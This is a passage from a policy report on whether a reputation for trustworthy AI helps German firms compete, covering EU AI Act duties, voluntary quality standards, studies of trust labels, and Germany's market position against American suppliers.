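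The Act also requires a quality management system, meaning fixed procedures for design, testing and dealing with faults. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to put such duties into practice. The German standards institute, DIN, issued a draft of the quality management standard, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), in February of that year.

For most uses on the law's high-risk list, the maker assesses the system's conformity itself, without an outside body. If it wrongly declares the system compliant, it has broken the law, and authorities can fine it or order the product off the market. Under the voluntary MISSION KI standard, by contrast, a maker that overstates its results in a report risks some embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit from a competitor.

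None of the voluntary schemes was designed for the most capable general-purpose models, which can write software or carry out long tasks on their own. A standard that starts from one described use does not fit a model with millions of uses. The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them, reduce risks to society at large and report serious incidents. The European Commission, not a German office, enforces these duties. The federal government plans its own AI safety institute. Testing such models would be a natural task for it, but critics fear it will be no more than a few pooled posts.

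### What "made in Germany" means for a system built on a foreign model

Suppose the company that makes the crack detector is in Stuttgart. It trains an American image model further on photographs from German factories and runs it in an American company's cloud. The company could argue that this training is the decisive last step that German courts look for, because the original model could not tell a crack from a scratch. A firm that only adds German menus to a foreign chatbot would have a much weaker case, like the computer seller that lost in court.

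The foreign parts also affect what the company can prove. VDE SPEC 90012 includes a criterion on whether the maker has documented where its data came from, and if a system uses several datasets, the worst grade counts. The Stuttgart company may have perfect records of its own photographs and still get a G because its American supplier will not disclose what data the original model was trained on.

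One solution is for suppliers to demonstrate the relevant grades for their own components. Under the specification, the company that builds the final product can then use those grades without checking them again. Similarly, the *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* from BSI, the federal cybersecurity office, is the basis for audits of cloud services that use machine learning, and customers can include the results in their own risk analysis. This works only if the supplier agrees to take part, and a small German customer can hardly force a large American supplier to do so.

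Updates are another problem, because a new version of the supplier's model may change the system enough for its MISSION KI result to lapse. A company that rents its model over the internet may not control when this happens, so dependence on a foreign supplier can undermine a quality claim even when the model is excellent. The government's newer concern with sovereignty is therefore relevant to quality.

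MISSION KI's six dimensions do not include a system's origin, so a French or American product could meet the criteria as easily as a German one. EU law makes it difficult for a government to help German firms by reserving a label for them. In 2002 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Germany over a quality label for food produced in Germany (case C-325/00), because the label could steer shoppers away from imports and so hinder trade between member states. The ruling was about goods, and much AI is provided as a service, but EU law protects trade in services too. A state label for AI would therefore probably have to be open to any product that meets the criteria, including products from foreign competitors.

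## Has a reputation for trustworthiness helped German AI compete?

A reputation for trustworthiness can help German AI compete only if buyers care about trustworthiness, can recognise it from a label or a good name, and then choose the trusted product or pay more for it. German firms also need products that can compete, and this is probably the condition they are least likely to meet. Experiments give fairly good evidence that labels can make people say they trust an AI system more, but they don't show that labels increase sales.

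### Do labels raise trust?

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested the Swiss Digital Trust Label, a real mark for digital services. To get the label, which lasts three years, a company must pass an outside audit against 35 criteria. The study surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population by age and gender. Each respondent picked one low-stakes use of AI, such as music recommendations, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis. They rated both systems from 0 to 100, read about the label, and rated them again as if each had received it.

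| Average rating | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

These gains are between 0.27 and 0.51 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to medium. They may be overestimates, because everyone rated the systems first without the label and then with it, and no comparison group rated them twice without it. Participants who had just read about the label could have guessed that their second rating was supposed to be higher.

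De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning whether people saw a label. In their first two experiments, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that screened applicants with an AI system. Among 128 people, a label raised the stated intention to use such systems by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. Among 232 people, a simple label raised it by 2.2 points, and one that listed the EU expert group's requirements for trustworthy AI raised it by 2.5. But the researchers recruited both groups through social media and direct messages, and many participants were students.

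Their third experiment, with 846 participants recruited to resemble the British population, is more informative. Average intention to use was 4.04 with the label and 3.40 without, a difference of just under half a standard deviation. Even this may overstate the label's effect, because the researchers told the comparison group that its system had not received a label.

The same experiment found that seeing a labelled system made people less willing to use an unlabelled one. They rated their intention to use it at 3.03, against 3.32 among people who had seen no label. A good system would therefore lose some trust if its maker had not paid for an audit. That gives makers a reason to join a scheme once buyers know it, but much less reason to join early. Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, some of whom said a label would need many participating companies before it meant much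 to them. The Swiss interviewees also worried about having too many labels to tell apart.

Research from Germany is less encouraging. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a pre-registered online study, found that seals generally did not affect trust in AI systems, although trust rose among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This seems to favour the well-known TÜV organisations.

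In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested a TÜV label directly. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. One group got an AI adviser with no quality assurance, another got one with a certificate from the TÜV AI.Lab, a third got one with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly, and a fourth got a human adviser.

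| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average sum invested |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no quality assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| AI, TÜV certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| AI, mathematical proof | 3.04 | €56,020 |
| Human | 3.27 | €59,696 |

The differences between the three AI advisers were not statistically significant for either trust or money. The study was too small to rule out a slight effect, but it had a good chance of detecting a moderate one.

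The wording may partly explain the contrast with the more positive results. Tausch and colleagues told participants that the TÜV certificate covered standards and processes and did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. De Almeida and colleagues told their participants that experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. If the wording made the difference, labels work partly because people assume they certify more than they do. None of these studies compared the two wordings directly, so this is only a guess.

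### From trust to purchases

None of these experiments observed a purchase, and none asked participants to pay more for a labelled system. Tausch and colleagues came closest, by asking participants to invest an imaginary inheritance. Their results suggest that trust matters for behaviour, since differences in trust accounted for about 24 per cent of the variation in how much people invested. However, the TÜV certificate did not produce that trust. Later news of a good or bad investment result affected trust much more than the kind of quality assurance did.

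Business customers may behave differently, since they can run their own tests and must satisfy their lawyers. For *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues interviewed 16 people who use or develop AI, most of them at companies. The interviewees saw prototype labels that graded models on properties such as accuracy and electricity use. They thought such labels could help specialists explain a model to decision-makers without technical knowledge, but disagreed about whether makers should certify their own models or leave it to someone else. The findings are useful for designing a label, but interviews with 16 volunteers can't show whether it would win contracts.

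Labels that raise trust also pose a safety problem. The systems in de Almeida's experiments were fictional, so participants could not check whether the label was deserved. A bad system with the same label would have received the same extra trust. In another experiment, summarised in OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. Certification at first raised their trust and made them less vigilant, but both effects diminished after they had used the system.

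A label may therefore help a company win a first trial but do less for repeat business. The safety risk is greatest early on, because users check the system less before they have learned where it fails. Some faults are also too rare or too hidden for an ordinary user ever to notice. Some of the people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed wanted figures on accuracy, which the Swiss label does not provide, and feared that a label alone could lead to "blind trust".

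### Does German origin count?

The reputation of "Made in Germany" may not extend to AI. According to a news report on the 2025 survey of origin labels, *made in germany takes the lead as most trusted product origin label* (2025), people associate "Made in the USA" with innovative fields such as AI, although that label ranked only fourth for trust. A German company selling AI therefore can't assume that it will have the reputation of a German carmaker. It may have a better chance of this if the AI is built into a machine that the customer already trusts.

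In practice, buyers tend to choose American suppliers. The Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (EFI), which advises the federal government, reports in *Entwicklung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Deutschland und Europa* (2026) that American companies such as Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI dominate digital technology in Europe, and that almost all of the most capable AI models come from the United States or China. Buyers may still prefer German suppliers in principle, but they can hardly act on that preference where no German product is comparable.

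A German company can also make an American model easier to sell by lending it local trust. In autumn 2025, OpenAI and SAP, Germany's largest software company, announced "OpenAI for Germany", under which they plan to offer OpenAI's models to German public authorities through the Delos cloud, taking German data protection rules into account. EFI points out that the Delos cloud uses Microsoft technology that is subject to the US CLOUD Act, so American authorities could still gain access to data stored in Europe.

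### What Germany has to sell

By EFI's figures, Germany is short of the third place in AI that the government was aiming for in August 2026. It ranked fifth in the world for AI publications in 2024, fifth for international AI patent applications between 2020 and 2022, and seventh for the number of AI companies. EFI rates Germany and the EU as strong in research, middling in patents and comparatively poor at developing innovative products.

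| Measure | Germany | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2023–2025 | 9 | France: 11 |
| AI companies, February 2025 | 1,980 | United States: 21,719 |
| AI-related spending, 2023 | €22 billion, or 0.53% of GDP | United States: €310 billion, or 1.22% |
| Companies with ten or more employees using AI, 2025 | 26% | Denmark: 42% |

Even the count of nine notable models slightly overstates what German companies have produced, because most of the models came from research institutions, often working with American partners. EFI names DeepL, deepset and Bosch as the German companies that have made notable models.

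Germany does not seem to lack founders. Start-ups less than five years old make up 31 per cent of its AI companies, about the same share as in the United States. Use of AI is also growing quickly, from 12 per cent of companies in 2023 to 26 per cent in 2025. But these adoption figures are weak evidence of how German AI products are doing, since a company that gives its staff an American chatbot also counts as a user.

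The gap is much larger in money and computing power. AI companies in the EU received about $13.8 billion in venture capital in 2025, compared with $135.8 billion in the United States. Germany's publicly documented AI computing capacity equals roughly 26,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Jülich, accounts for about 24,000 of them. EU state aid rules allow companies to use such public machines only for early, pre-competitive work. The computing capacity figures cover only a tenth to a fifth of the world's large computing centres, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers.

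### Aleph Alpha and DeepL

Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company founded in 2019, tried to use trust as a selling point for its language models. It described them to German companies and public authorities as explainable and independent of American suppliers. In November 2023 it announced funding of more than $500 million from backers including Bosch, SAP and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Much of that sum was research money and future orders rather than equity.

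Less than a year later, the company shifted its business towards PhariaAI, software that helps organisations build and run AI applications. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model was not enough of a business. The company's promise had attracted investors and public customers, but it had not brought in enough to keep up with the leading American developers.

By 2026, Aleph Alpha appears in EFI's account only as the maker of a publicly subsidised model with 7 billion parameters, designed for German-speaking countries. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and the leading commercial models have more than 500 billion. Mistral, a French company that also promotes European independence, released an open model with up to 675 billion parameters in December 2025. Both firms could make a similar case about sovereignty and were subject to EU law, so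 neither factor explains much of the difference between them.

DeepL, a translation company from Cologne, had an easier product to sell because anyone who reads two languages can try its free version and compare the result with a rival's. A German label would have added little to that comparison. DeepL also promises paying customers that it will not use their texts to train its models, which matters to a law firm with confidential contracts. Trust probably helped it turn satisfied users into business customers, but the quality of the translations came first.

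Siemens's medical business is a better example of trust in a regulated market. Hospitals already know the company from its scanners, and medical devices must meet legal requirements before they can be sold. An unknown start-up would not benefit from that history just by being German. AI accounts for 25.7 per cent of the medical business's international patent applications, compared with less than 10 per cent at most other large German applicants. That share indicates where the company is investing, but not whether customers prefer its AI.

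### Did regulation hold German firms back?

Wildberger, the digital minister, has argued that strict rules give trustworthy suppliers an advantage. EFI's evidence on data protection mostly suggests the opposite. Developers of some German research models delayed release for several months because of legal concerns about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), then published them only under research licences, which ruled out commercial use. Meanwhile, American companies successfully sell models in Europe that, according to EFI, were not trained in line with the GDPR. EFI calls this almost absurd. The GDPR can't protect firms that comply with it from competition if buyers can easily get models from firms that did not.

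The AI Act also adds costs. EFI considers parts of it very laborious to implement, and fears that the process for writing its technical standards gives too little attention to small firms. But the Act is too recent to explain most of the gap. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied only since August 2025, although some companies may have held back earlier in anticipation.

A second explanation is money, electricity and market size, which have little to do with caution about AI and would matter whatever reputation German AI had. A data centre in Germany can wait up to seven years for its grid connection, and electricity makes up about half of its running costs. Start-ups that expand across Europe face different national rules and markets. German tax law can make employees pay tax on company shares before they have sold them, which makes it harder for young firms to attract skilled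 staff.

Comparisons between countries only partly separate the explanations. France produced slightly more notable models than Germany under the same GDPR and AI Act, and a higher share of companies use AI in Denmark, Finland and Sweden than in Germany. EU rules can't explain these differences unless national authorities apply them very differently. Britain kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU, yet its AI companies received $12.1 billion in venture capital in 2025, nearly as much as those in the whole EU, so the GDPR alone does not seem to drive investors away. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the comparison leaves open how much that law matters.

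The two explanations also overlap. American developers, according to EFI, seem willing to accept legal uncertainty and lawsuits to reach the market quickly. A company with billions of dollars can take that risk, while a small German firm may have to consult a lawyer first. The same rule can thus do more damage to firms with less capital. Scale probably explains most of the gap in the largest models, with data rules making it somewhat worse. These figures cannot show whether German AI companies would have done even worse without a reputation for trustworthiness.

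### AI as a product for an origin mark

AI meets the conditions for an informative origin mark unevenly.

| Condition | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| Buyers can't judge quality before paying, but find out later | Sometimes. A factory will notice broken parts, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that the software was at fault. |
| Makers in the country are alike in quality for a reason tied to the place | Doubtful. The main legal requirements apply across the EU, and German AI firms make very different products. |
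| The work that decides quality happens in the country | Often not, if the product depends on a foreign general-purpose model. |
| Someone can detect bad makers and make them pay | Partly. Authorities can fine makers of high-risk systems, but the voluntary MISSION KI standard has no seal to withdraw. |
| False use of the mark is risky | Yes, at least for plainly false claims. It is harder to say when a modified foreign model becomes German. |
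| The country has a record in this kind of product | In some fields, such as translation and medical technology, but not in the largest language models. |

The trustworthy AI brand suits industrial AI best, because manufacturers can measure how many defects a system misses, and German suppliers can draw on the industrial data and know-how that the government has counted on since 2018.

That advantage depends on firms combining their data, because one company often has too little to train a good specialised model. Many firms are reluctant to share data because they fear exposing trade secrets or breaking data protection law. In an April 2025 survey that EFI cites, only 9 per cent of companies used data spaces, which are shared systems for exchanging data under agreed rules, and another 40 per cent were considering it.
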